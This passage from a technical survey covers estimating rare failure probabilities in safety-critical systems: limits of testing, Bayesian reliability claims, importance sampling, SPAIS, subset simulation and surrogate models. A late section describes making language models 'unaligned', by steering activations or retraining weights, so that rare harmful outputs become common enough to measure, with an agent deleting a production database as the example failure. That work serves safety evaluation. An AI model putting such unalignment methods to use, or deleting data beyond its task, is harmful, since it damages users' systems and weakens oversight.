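This system also produces $N$ clean runs with probability above δ/(1 − δ), and when it does, the procedure answers "zero" with probability at least 1 − δ. Multiplying these probabilities shows that the procedure errs with probability greater than δ. For example, with three billion runs and δ = 5%, a system with μ = 10⁻¹² passes every run 99.7% of the time, so the procedure wrongly answers "zero" in at least 94.7% of tests.

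Swamy also proves a limit for a more modest question. To tell whether μ is at most ρ or more than 2ρ, any procedure needs at least

$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta-1)}{4\rho}$$

runs. For ρ = 10⁻⁹ and a 5% chance of error, that is about 736 million. A cleverer statistical analysis of the same passes and failures can therefore save some runs, but the number still grows as 1/ρ. Faster estimators need fewer runs because they change how often dangerous disturbances occur.

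### Extrapolating from shorter tests

If a direct test takes too long, developers might extrapolate from a shorter one. Reliability growth models do this by fitting a curve to the times between failures as developers find and repair faults. The curve predicts how reliable the program is after the latest repair.

Butler and Finelli applied such a model to an experiment with six programs. In one of them, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth. At ten inputs per second, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight requires a failure probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued, the developers would reach that level after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. For the six programs, the time to find the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

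These times are so long because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In data that Littlewood and Strigini give from a command and control system, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, from 6,380 to 74,364 units, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units. Littlewood and Strigini also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation.

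Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two or more fail together on about three inputs in 10¹². At one input per second, the system fails about once in 10⁸ hours, although the developers only had to test each version for a failure rate of one in a million.

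This all depends on failures being independent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, possibly because some inputs are difficult for every programmer.

Detecting that versions fail together more often than independence predicts can take as long as the test the developers wanted to avoid. Suppose each version fails once in 10⁵ hours, and two fail together once in 10⁷ hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would calculate a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, more than 300 times too low. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can never confirm independence at the reliability that matters, although they can disprove it.

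### What a clean record says about the future

Littlewood and Strigini ask a more practical question: if a system has run for $t_0$ hours without a failure, how likely is it to run for another $t$ hours without one? They answer it with Bayesian statistics. The assessor expresses their beliefs before the test as a probability distribution, called the prior, and updates it with the test results.

Suppose the system fails at an unknown constant rate λ per hour, and the assessor considers every rate equally plausible at first. The chance of surviving $t_0$ hours at rate λ is $e^{-\lambda t_0}$, so after the test the probability density of λ is $t_0e^{-\lambda t_0}$. Averaging the chance of surviving another $t$ hours over this density gives

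$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,t_0e^{-\lambda t_0}\,d\lambda=\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

For $t=t_0$ this is one half, so a period without failure gives even odds of an equally long failure-free period in the future. An assessor with this prior needs to have seen a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of a billion more.

An assessor with a more favourable prior needs less testing, but then the conclusion comes mostly from the prior. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, an assessor wants a 50% chance that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but has tested it for only 1,000 hours, also without failure. With the prior above, the chance of surviving a million hours is 1,000/1,001,000, or about 0.1%. They find a prior that gives a 50% chance after the same test, but it already gives a 45.8% chance before the test, so the 1,000 hours add only 4.2 percentage points.

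A company's past successes are too weak to justify such a prior. Suppose a development method has produced ten systems, all of which turned out to be reliable enough. If the assessor had no opinion about the method beforehand, the probability that it succeeds again after n successes in a row is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 11/12 here. That leaves a chance of about 8% that the new system isn't reliable enough, which is far too high when the target is 10⁻⁹. Littlewood and Strigini think even this calculation is probably optimistic, because a new system is never quite like the old ones.

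### Adding evidence from outside the tests

Prior knowledge still has some value. Engineers know how a system was designed, how simple it is and which parts they have checked, and a calculation that ignores this wastes information. However, it is difficult to express this knowledge as a prior without adding unjustified optimism.

With conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor needs to specify very little of the prior distribution. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), the assessor states one belief, for example 99% confidence that the system fails on at most 0.05% of demands. Many priors fit that belief, and the method finds the one that gives the highest probability of failure on the next demand.

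Before any tests, the worst prior puts the 99% exactly at 0.05% and the remaining 1% on a system that always fails. The chance of failure is then 0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01, or about 1.05%. A single success rules out a system that always fails, so after the tests begin, the worst case for the remaining 1% is a failure probability $z$ low enough to have survived them. If the assessor has confidence $1-x$ in the limit $y$, the failure probability after $n$ clean demands is at most the largest value, over all $z$ above $y$, of

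$$\frac{y(1-y)^n(1-x)+z(1-z)^n x}{(1-y)^n(1-x)+(1-z)^n x}$$

The table gives the results of this formula for three levels of prior confidence in the same limit of 0.0005.

| Prior confidence | No tests | 50 clean demands | 5,000 clean demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0105 | 0.00057 | 0.00050 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.0013 | 0.00051 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.0060 | 0.00056 |

From the same 50 failure-free demands, the assessor with 99% prior confidence gets a figure about ten times lower than the one with 50%. Without a prior, those demands only show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 5.8%. After 5,000 failure-free demands, the three assessors almost agree. If the prior belief were about 10⁻⁹ instead of 0.0005, the same agreement would take about 2.5 billion failure-free demands. For such strict targets, any practical number of tests falls in the left-hand part of the table,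 where prior confidence determines the result.

None of the figures falls below 0.0005, however long the test, because the assessor has said nothing about lower values. Bishop and colleagues regard this as too pessimistic. They let the assessor add a prior probability that the system has no faults. The figures can then approach zero as the system handles more demands without failure. They think an expert could defend such a belief for a system with a simple job, a simple design and some formal proof of correctness. Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, also considers perfection possible for sufficiently simple software.

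Tests alone give little support to the belief that a system is perfect. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is perfect and a 90% chance that it fails once in ten million demands. After 10,000 demands without a failure, the probability that it is perfect rises only from 10% to 10.01%, because the system would almost certainly have passed in either case. This example illustrates Swamy's result in practice.

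Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied conservative Bayesian inference to self-driving cars. They object that earlier estimates of the required mileage ignore everything known about a car before it goes on the road. A follow-up, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), finds that prior knowledge can help substantially if the car's design justifies strong expectations of safety, a demanding condition for a car that relies on large neural networks. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a safety engineers' mailing list in December 2025, one of the researchers defends the approach as more realistic than counting miles alone, but concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the result depends heavily on the assessor's initial confidence.

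### Targets that tests can reach

Sometimes engineers can redesign the wider system so that the software doesn't need an extremely low failure probability. Bishop and colleagues describe this at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station licensed in the early 1990s. Its software-based protection system was supposed to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence was strong enough. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 was enough, partly because the plant also had a simpler hardware protection system. Later tests supported that figure with high confidence. Supporting it at 99% confidence takes about 4,600 demands without a failure.

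Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that even a rough estimate of software's failure rate is useful. Suppose a machine fails if component C fails, or if components A and B, which back each other up, both fail. B has a failure rate of 10⁻² and C a rate of 10⁻⁵. A is software, and engineers who cannot measure its failure rate sometimes enter a tiny one such as 10⁻³¹. C then appears to be the only component worth improving. But if A's rate is actually 10⁻², A and B fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁴, ten times as often as C. Estimating A's rate to within a factor of ten would be enough to show where improvement is needed.

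Small programs can be tested thoroughly. Ashmore ran 320 tests per second of a control algorithm already in use, on one processor core. At that speed, it takes about four hours to run the 4.61 million tests that, if none fails, show with 99% confidence that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁶. A program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags has only 2²⁷, or about 134 million, possible inputs. A 32-core computer can try them all within a day, which leaves no sampling error.

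For software that runs continuously, the 4.61 million tests become 4.61 million hours of testing, which Ashmore considers barely plausible. Ten thousand machines running in real time would complete them in 19 days. For a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the same machines would need about 53 years.

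## Methods that reach rare failures with fewer simulations

Plain random simulation needs about 100/μ runs to estimate a failure probability μ with a relative error of 10%, because nearly every run is safe. An evaluator can reach the same precision with far fewer runs by simulating dangerous disturbances more often than they really occur and correcting the estimate for this.

### Importance sampling

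In importance sampling, the evaluator draws disturbances from a proposal distribution that makes failures more common, then gives each failure less weight. If the proposal makes a sequence of disturbances 1,000 times as likely as it is in real operation, a failure from that sequence counts as one thousandth of a failure. For $N$ runs drawn from a proposal with density $q(\tau)$, the estimate is

$$\hat\mu_{\text{IS}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{failing runs}}\frac{p(\tau)}{q(\tau)}$$

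where the ratio $w(\tau)=p(\tau)/q(\tau)$ is the importance weight and safe runs count as zero. The estimate is right on average because $q$ cancels:

$$\int q(\tau)\,\frac{p(\tau)}{q(\tau)}\,\mathbb{1}\{f(\tau)\ge\gamma\}\,d\tau=\int p(\tau)\,\mathbb{1}\{f(\tau)\ge\gamma\}\,d\tau=\mu$$

This only works if $q(\tau)$ is positive for every failing trajectory that can occur under the disturbance model. If the proposal never produces a pedestrian who speeds up, the estimate leaves out every collision with such a pedestrian, however many runs the evaluator adds. The proposal can leave out trajectories that don't fail, because they contribute nothing to μ.

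A system with a single disturbance $x$ shows how much this can save. Suppose $x$ has a standard normal distribution and the system fails when $x$ is above 4. Then μ is 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, and plain simulation needs about 3.2 million runs for a relative error of 10%. As a proposal, take a normal distribution with the same standard deviation but centred on 4, so that half of the runs fail. The weight is

$$w(x)=\frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{e^{-(x-4)^2/2}}=e^{8-4x}$$

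Suppose five runs draw the values 3.1, 3.8, 4.2, 4.5 and 5.3. The first two are safe and count as zero. The other three have weights of 1.51 × 10⁻⁴, 4.54 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.85 × 10⁻⁶. Adding these and dividing by five gives 3.96 × 10⁻⁵, which is 25% too high. An error this small is lucky, because the relative standard error with five runs is 95%. It falls to 10% with about 450 runs, 7,000 times fewer than plain simulation needs to reach the same error.

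Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance of such an estimate into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu_{\text{IS}})=\frac{\mu^2}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{\chi^2}{r}\right]$$

Here $r$ is the share of runs that fail under the proposal, and $\chi^2$ measures how unevenly the proposal raises the probabilities of different failures. It is zero if the proposal raises them all by the same factor. In the example, the first part equals 1 and the second about 3.5, so uneven weights cause more than three quarters of the variance. A failure at $x=4$ has 55 times the weight of one at $x=5$.

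A proposal that produces many failures can still be a bad one. If the evaluator reduces the proposal's standard deviation from 1 to 0.5, half of the runs still fail, but the variance of the estimate becomes infinite. This happens because the narrower proposal almost never draws values far above 4, whose weights grow without limit. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Renganathan and Booth, 2026) notes that a poor proposal can do worse than plain simulation.

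### The ideal proposal and why nobody can use it

The best possible proposal produces only failures, each as often as it occurs among real failures:

$$q^*(\tau)=\frac{p(\tau)\,\mathbb{1}\{f(\tau)\ge\gamma\}}{\mu}$$

Under this proposal, every run has the weight $p(\tau)/q^*(\tau)=\mu$, so the estimate would have zero variance and a single run would give the exact answer. But the formula for $q^*$ contains $\mu$, so the evaluator would have to know the answer before calculating any weights.

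An evaluator can draw runs from $q^*$ without knowing μ, because the shape of $q^*$ depends only on $p(\tau)$ and on which trajectories fail. But calculating the weights still requires μ. In practice, evaluators therefore look for a proposal that is close in shape to $q^*$ and whose density they can calculate.

For a system that moves step by step, the ideal proposal also depends on the current state. Take the three-state car from the discussion of exact computation, which starts in "safe" and has three steps left, so that μ = 0.00209. Normally it moves to "close" with probability 0.01 and from there collides with probability 0.1. The ideal proposal raises these probabilities to 0.526 and 0.909. The weight of a run that does both is

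$$\frac{0.01}{0.526}\times\frac{0.1}{0.909}=0.00209$$

which is μ, as it should be. To find the raised probabilities, one multiplies each normal probability by the chance of failing from the next state and divides by the chance of failing from the current one. This requires the failure probability from every state the car might reach, including the starting state, where it is μ. Yang and colleagues run into the same circle with language models, where the perfect guide for choosing the next word is the probability that the text will end in failure.

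### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method searches a simple family of proposals, such as normal distributions, for the member closest to the ideal. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. For normal distributions, the best mean is the weighted average of the disturbances that caused failures.

At the beginning there are usually no failures to average, so the method starts with an easier target and makes it harder in each round:

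1. Simulate a batch of runs from the current proposal.
2. Set a temporary threshold $\gamma_t$ that the most dangerous 10% of the runs reach. If more than 10% reach the real threshold γ, use γ.
3. Move the mean of the proposal to

$$m_{t+1}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{1}\{f(x_i)\ge\gamma_t\}\,x_i}{\sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{1}\{f(x_i)\ge\gamma_t\}}$$

The spread of the proposal has a similar update. For the system that fails above 4, with the standard deviation fixed at 1, the method takes three rounds if the batches are large:

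| Round | Mean of proposal | Threshold | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 4 | 4.23 |

A proposal centred on 4.23 is about as good as one centred on 4. Three rounds of 1,000 runs and 450 runs for the final estimate add up to 3,450 runs, instead of 3.2 million.

The method does worse when failures lie in separate regions. If the system also failed below −4, a single normal distribution would either cover only one side or be so wide that most runs fell in the safe middle. Using the same distribution at every time step causes a related problem. To topple a pendulum efficiently, the evaluator should push it in the direction it is already leaning, but a fixed distribution can't change with the pendulum's lean.

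### SPAIS: a proposal that depends on the state

Delecki and colleagues developed State-dependent Proposal Adaptive Importance Sampling (SPAIS) to deal with this. Its proposal is a small neural network that takes the current state and returns the mean and covariance of a normal distribution for the next disturbance. For the F-16, the network only has to learn a distribution over six disturbances at a time, given 13 state variables, instead of one over all 1,200 disturbances in a run.

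The weights are also easy to calculate. The proposal replaces only the disturbance model, so all the other factors in a trajectory's density cancel and leave one ratio per time step:

$$w(\tau)=\frac{d(x_1\mid s_1)}{q_\theta(x_1\mid s_1)}\times\cdots\times\frac{d(x_T\mid s_T)}{q_\theta(x_T\mid s_T)}$$

where θ stands for the network's parameters. The evaluator therefore doesn't need to know how the system under test chooses its actions. The drawback is that small differences multiply. If the ratio is 0.95 at each of 200 steps, the weight is 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, and if it is 1.05, the weight is about 17,300.

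To train the network, SPAIS needs examples of likely failures, which are exactly what the evaluator lacks. The ordinary failure indicator is no help early on because it treats a near miss and a completely uneventful run alike. SPAIS replaces it during training with a smooth curve:

$$P_\beta(f(\tau)-\gamma)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(f(\tau)-\gamma)/\beta}}$$

Delecki and colleagues set β to 0.01. If $f$ is minus the smallest gap in metres, a run in which the car just touches the pedestrian gets a value of 0.5, a gap of 1 centimetre gets 0.27 and a gap of 5 centimetres gets 0.007. Safe runs therefore get higher values the closer they came to a collision.

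The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Train the network to imitate the disturbance model, and simulate a starting set of trajectories.
2. Simulate the same number of new trajectories with the current proposal, and store each one's score and importance weight.
3. Pair each new trajectory τ′ with one in the set, τ. Replace τ with τ′ with probability $\min(1,\tilde w(\tau')/\tilde w(\tau))$, where $\tilde w(\tau)=w(\tau)\,P_\beta(f(\tau)-\gamma)$.
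4. Adjust the network so that it produces trajectories like those in the set more often.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then estimate μ from all the stored runs.

The rule in step 3 favours trajectories that are dangerous and that the proposal produces too rarely compared with the disturbance model. The second condition makes the set less likely to fill up with severe but very improbable crashes. The smooth curve affects only training, because the final estimate uses the exact failure indicator.

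### Results on four systems

Delecki and colleagues compared SPAIS with three other methods on the pendulum, the crosswalk, the aircraft collision-avoidance system and the F-16. One of the three was a version of cross-entropy that ignores the state, and another, PG-AIS, learns its proposal by reinforcement learning. The pendulum fails if it tips more than 45 degrees to either side. In the collision-avoidance problem, the disturbance is the intruder's rate of climb or descent.

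Each method had ten trials per system, with 50,000 runs per trial, including those used for learning. The entries for the methods give the average error as a percentage of μ, the spread between trials and, in brackets, the average absolute error.

| | Pendulum | Crosswalk | Aircraft | F-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ | 1.96 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.90 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.23 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.59 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Failures expected in 50,000 random runs | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
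| Plain simulation | −39 ± 99 (81) | 15 ± 36 (28) | 30 ± 55 (54) | 39 ± 88 (74) |
| Cross-entropy | −54 ± 5 (53) | −22 ± 11 (22) | −18 ± 50 (26) | 63 ± 175 (113) |
| PG-AIS | −41 ± 28 (47) | −26 ± 55 (41) | −91 ± 10 (91) | −91 ± 45 (94) |
| SPAIS | −4 ± 6 (6) | −2 ± 13 (9) | −5 ± 27 (18) | 6 ± 10 (9) |

Plain simulation estimates the failure probability correctly on average, so its average errors here are due to chance. On the pendulum, it would produce an average of about one failure per trial, and about 38% of trials would have no failures and return an estimate of zero.

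The cross-entropy result on the pendulum is more worrying. The proposal pushed the pendulum only one way, so the samples missed falls in the other direction. If both directions are equally likely, the estimate should be about 50% too low, close to the 54% in the table. The ten trials also agreed closely, so repeating the estimate would not have revealed the error. In the aircraft problem, the same method mostly simulated intruders below the aircraft, while SPAIS simulated them above and below about equally.

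SPAIS had the smallest errors on all four systems. To match its average errors, plain simulation would need roughly 0.9 million to 9 million runs, or 18 to 180 times as many as SPAIS. The learned proposals also show how each system fails. At the crosswalk, the pedestrian sometimes slows down, staying in front of the car longer. With the F-16, SPAIS increases the error in the measured roll angle just before the aircraft should pull up, which delays the manoeuvre.

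The true values of μ in this comparison are estimates from ten million random runs. These runs contain about 200 to 660 failures per system, so the estimates have standard errors of about 4% to 7%. SPAIS's average errors of 2% to 6% could therefore come entirely from errors in these estimates and chance. The experiment also does not show how well SPAIS works when μ is 10⁻⁹, where a similarly accurate estimate from random runs would take at least 200 billion runs.

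### Subset simulation

Subset simulation, also called splitting, reaches a rare failure through a series of more common events. Suppose a tenth of all random runs at a crosswalk bring the car within 3 metres of the pedestrian, a tenth of those bring it within 1.5 metres, and the same happens again at 0.7 metres, 0.2 metres and finally a collision. The probability of a collision is then 0.1⁵, or 10⁻⁵. In general, if $F_1,\dots,F_L$ are increasingly dangerous events and $F_L$ is failure,

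$$\mu=P(F_1)\,P(F_2\mid F_1)\cdots P(F_L\mid F_{L-1})$$

Each factor is large enough to estimate with a modest number of runs. If the runs were independent, 4,500 runs at each of the five levels would give a relative error of 10%, for a total of 22,500 runs, compared with ten million for plain simulation. For μ = 10⁻⁹, the same error would require nine levels with 8,100 runs each, or 72,900 runs in total, compared with 100 billion for plain simulation.

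The difficulty is in producing runs for the later levels. To estimate how many runs within 3 metres also come within 1.5 metres, the evaluator needs a fair sample of runs within 3 metres. Subset simulation gets this sample from a Markov chain, a sequence in which each run is a slightly changed version of the last:

1. Start with a run that has already come within 3 metres.
2. Change its disturbances a little and simulate again.
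3. If the new run stays more than 3 metres away, reject it and count the old run again. Otherwise accept it with a probability that depends on how likely its disturbances are under the disturbance model.
4. Repeat from the current run.

If the chain continues for long enough, it visits the runs within 3 metres in the right proportions. But consecutive runs resemble each other, so a thousand of them contain less information than a thousand independent ones, and the run counts above are too low.

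The chain also has to mix well, which means moving freely between all the ways of getting close to failure. Suppose the car can hit either a pedestrian who speeds up or one its sensors fail to detect. Small changes may never turn one kind of run into the other without passing through safe runs, which the chain rejects. The estimate then depends on which kinds of run survived the early levels, and it leaves out any failure mode that none of them represents.

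*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (Helal and Elvira, 2025) keeps the increasingly strict thresholds but replaces the Markov chains with several normal proposal distributions, which it updates by cross-entropy. Its method, SAIS, assigns each dangerous run to the proposal most likely to have produced it, so different proposals converge on different failure modes.

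One of the paper's tests has two inputs, four separate failing regions and a μ of 6.4 × 10⁻⁵. With four proposals and 200 runs per round, the method had a root-mean-square error of 16%. An older version of subset simulation, with a single proposal and the same number of runs per round, did only moderately worse, at 21%. A competing cross-entropy method with four proposals had an error of 527% and ended up covering only two of the four regions.

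With only two proposals, SAIS had an error between 34% and 46%. An evaluator therefore needs enough proposals to cover all the failure modes, without knowing how many modes there are.

Helal and Elvira also tested the methods with more disturbances. The system fails when a sum of normal disturbances is too large, so μ is 2.33 × 10⁻⁴ regardless of how many there are. With 80 disturbances, the older single-proposal method gave 5.56 × 10⁻¹², about 40 million times too low, and the cross-entropy method gave about twice the true value. The SAIS estimate was within 10% of the true value. The F-16 problem is harder because it has 15 times as many disturbances and a failing region of unknown shape.

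### Neural bridge sampling

When gradients are available, the Markov chain can move more purposefully. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues introduced neural bridge sampling in 2020, a relative of subset simulation that uses gradients. Instead of strict thresholds, it has a penalty that increases with a run's distance from failure:

$$p_\beta(\tau)=\frac{1}{Z_\beta}\,p(\tau)\,e^{-\beta\,\max(0,\;\gamma-f(\tau))}$$

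Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z_\beta$ is the constant that makes the total probability equal to 1. If β is 2 per metre, a run that misses the pedestrian by 1 metre keeps 13.5% of its original density before division by $Z_\beta$, and a run that misses by 3 metres keeps 0.25%. When β is 0, there is no penalty and $Z_\beta$ is 1. As β grows, the density of the safe runs approaches 0 and $Z_\beta$ approaches μ.

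The method increases β in stages and estimates the ratio of $Z_\beta$ between neighbouring stages. Multiplying the ratios gives $Z_\beta$ at the last stage, and a final correction for the remaining safe runs gives μ. At each stage, the chain follows the gradient towards failure, so it can take longer steps without rejecting most of them.

The name comes from bridge sampling, a standard way to estimate such a ratio from samples of both distributions. Bridge sampling works best when the two distributions overlap, so a neural network learns to transform the samples so that they overlap more.

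Delecki and colleagues consider Markov-chain methods of this kind mostly suitable for low-dimensional problems, unless the system is differentiable or the evaluator has specialist knowledge of it. They did not test neural bridge sampling, so there is no direct comparison with SPAIS on their four systems.

### Surrogate models

If each simulation is slow, the evaluator can fit a surrogate model to the first runs and use it to choose the next ones. Bayesian Safety Validation, by Moss and colleagues, uses a Gaussian process as the surrogate. This statistical model predicts the outcome at an untested point from the results at nearby points and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction.

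In every round, the method selects three points to simulate:

- **Exploration:** a point where the surrogate is very uncertain.
- **Boundary refinement:** a point on the predicted border between safe and failing inputs.
- **Failure sampling:** a random point from the predicted failing region, with likelier points chosen more often.

The exploration and boundary rules initially favour inputs that are likely in real operation, but this preference fades over time. After the last round, the method evaluates the surrogate on a fine grid of inputs. The estimate of μ is the share of the total probability at grid points where the surrogate predicts failure. This step takes little computation because it requires no further simulation.

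Moss and colleagues tested the rules on a problem with two inputs and two separate square failing regions. With 90 runs, all three rules together gave an error of 3.6%. Boundary refinement alone gave an error of 94%, because without exploration it can concentrate on the first failing region it finds. With 999 runs, the full method had an error of 0.7%, while the same surrogate fitted to random or evenly spread points had errors of 17% to 27%.

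They then applied the method to a neural network that detects runways in camera images for an autonomous cargo aircraft. The surrogate's inputs were the approach angle and the distance to the runway rather than pixels, and a flight simulator produced each image from those two values. The detector missed the runway in 571 of 999 images. The estimate of μ was 5.8 × 10⁻³, and it settled after a little over 400 images.

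Plain simulation would have produced only about six failures in 999 images, and would need about 17,000 images to reach a relative error of 10%. The accuracy of the estimate is unknown because there is no reference value to compare it with. At the time of publication, the aircraft's developers were using this work to supplement their certification process with the US Federal Aviation Administration.

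This method works very well with two inputs. The grid has 500 values per input, or 250,000 points, but with six inputs it would have 1.6 × 10¹⁶. Moss and colleagues suggest other sampling methods for larger problems, but a surrogate also needs many more runs to learn a failure region in many dimensions. Fitting a Gaussian process also becomes slow, because computing time grows with the cube of the number of runs. The method therefore suits scenarios that a few numbers can describe, while SPAIS is designed for long sequences of disturbances.

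Another weakness is that the final estimate trusts the surrogate. If the surrogate wrongly marks part of the failing region as safe, μ comes out too low. Renganathan and Booth correct for this with a second term:

$$\mu=P(\text{surrogate predicts failure})+\big[\mu-P(\text{surrogate predicts failure})\big]$$

One method estimates the failure probability as the surrogate's failure probability plus a correction for the surrogate's errors. It estimates the first from a very large number of surrogate predictions, which take little compute, and the correction from simulated runs, by importance sampling. Suppose the surrogate's failure probability is 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, but the simulated runs show that its false alarms are more probable than its missed failures by 0.2 × 10⁻⁴. The corrected estimate is 0.8 × 10⁻⁴. The surrogate also helps to build the proposal distribution for importance sampling, so the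 same simulations serve both purposes.

In one engineering test, a rotating shaft with five random inputs had a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁶. Renganathan and Booth report estimating this accurately with fewer than 100 simulations, whereas plain simulation would need about 21 million for a relative error of 10%. The method can use so few simulations because the shaft's behaviour follows a smooth formula. Renganathan and Booth acknowledge that the method scales poorly with the number of inputs and that sudden jumps in the system's behaviour could slow it down.

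The method draws a slowly shrinking share of the runs from the original input distribution to avoid overlooking a failing region. Its proposal distribution provably approaches the ideal one as the number of runs grows without limit. Within a few hundred runs, however, the draws from the original distribution would almost never hit an isolated region with a probability of one in a million.

### Rare outputs of language models

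Researchers have recently applied the same ideas to language models, which write text by randomly drawing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The random draws correspond to the disturbances, and the finished text corresponds to the trajectory. Yang and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that deletes a production database. If a billion people use such agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure could happen many times.

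Wu and Hilton (2025) studied how to estimate very small failure probabilities when the input is random and the language model always picks its most likely next token. Later work keeps the input fixed and estimates how often the model's random choices lead to a bad output.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate the probability that a language model gives a harmful answer to a given question. The proposal distribution is an unsafe version of the model, made by steering its internal activations. According to Yang and colleagues, the method reduces the number of samples by a factor of 10 to 20 for probabilities around 10⁻⁴. But it requires examples of the harmful behaviour, which become hard to collect when the behaviour is much rarer.

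Yang and colleagues' own method, Iterative Unalignment, doesn't need such examples. It changes the weights of the model itself until the event becomes common, then corrects for the change. As in SPAIS, the importance weight is a product over steps, here with one ratio per token. The training pursues two goals at once:

- It rewards the changed model for a signal related to the event. If the event is that a certain word appears, the signal is the average log-probability of that word at each step.
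- It penalises the changed model for differing from the original in its predictions of the next token.

If the penalty is too weak, the model learns a few unnatural ways to produce the event and rarely samples the ways that are most likely under the original model. If the penalty is too strong, the event stays rare. The algorithm adjusts the penalty during training based on how uneven the importance weights are.

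The tests used GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion. Most events were the appearance of a particular token, because reliable reference values exist for these events. At each step, the model outputs a probability for every next token, so even a text that doesn't contain the chosen token helps to estimate how often it would appear.

For events with a probability between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in texts of 50 tokens, Iterative Unalignment needed about 1,100 samples, compared with about 92 million for plain sampling. It was still about 950 times more efficient when training was included. The accuracy requirement was loose, with 95% of estimates having to fall within a factor of ten of the true value. A cross-entropy method that adjusted the model's activations or outputs gave no measurable improvement over plain sampling for these longer texts.

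Because it requires training, the method is a poor choice for more common events. The next table covers GPT-2 Small and ten-token texts in which three given words appear in order. A saving below 1 means plain sampling took less compute.

| Words | μ | Plain samples | Samples after training | Saving in computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the, was, and | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 |
| the, was, people | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 28,999 | 256 | 0.42 |
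| a, the, king | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 |
| the, was, village | 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6 |
| the, was, connect | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 |

When the three words could appear in any order, the largest saving in computation was only 11, because the proposal had to cover every order.

These events are much simpler than an agent deleting a database. That would require finding a suitable training signal, such as the probability that the agent issues a delete command. The signal may include harmless cases, but if it leaves out some of the ways the event can happen, the penalty can't recover them. The method also needs the model's weights, so an outside evaluator who can only send prompts and read the answers can't use it.

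Methods based on Markov chains are particularly hard to apply to text, because text consists of separate tokens and can't change by an arbitrarily small amount. When Yang and colleagues tested one such method, it recorded no events with a probability below about 10⁻⁵. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) avoids the problem by sampling from the model's internal activations, which are continuous.

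## How an estimate can be far too low and look reliable

Evaluators usually judge an accelerated estimate of μ by its standard error, which they calculate from the same runs as the estimate. If these runs never enter one of the failing regions, the estimate leaves out that region's probability, and the standard error does not reflect the omission.

### A system that fails on two sides

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves this for a system with one normally distributed disturbance that fails when the disturbance is very high or very low. Suppose the system fails when the disturbance $x$ is at least 4 or at most −3.6. The upper region has a probability of 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ and the lower one 1.59 × 10⁻⁴, so the total failure probability μ is 1.91 × 10⁻⁴.

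An evaluator who knows only about the upper region might use a normal proposal distribution centred on 4 with a standard deviation of 1, which works very well for a system that fails only above 4. With 10,000 runs, about half fail and the estimate settles near 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, about one sixth of the true value. The reported relative standard error is 2.1%, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 3.04 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.30 × 10⁻⁵. The true value is more than 200 reported standard errors above the estimate.

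The lower region begins 7.6 standard deviations from the centre of the proposal, so a run reaches it with probability 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴. The evaluator would need about 68 trillion runs to expect one such failure. In 10,000 runs, plain simulation has an 80% chance of finding at least one. Compared with plain simulation, the proposal makes failures in the upper region about 16,000 times more common and those in the lower region about 11 billion times rarer.

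The theorem covers any system of this kind that fails above γ or below −kγ, where k is between 0 and 3. As γ grows, the true relative variance grows exponentially. But if the number of runs grows only as a power of γ, the estimate still approaches the probability of the upper region alone, and the reported relative variance grows slowly.

Arief and colleagues explain the problem in terms of dominating points. A dominating point is the most likely failure in its part of the failing region. For independent standard normal disturbances, a set of failing points is a dominating set if every failing $x$ satisfies

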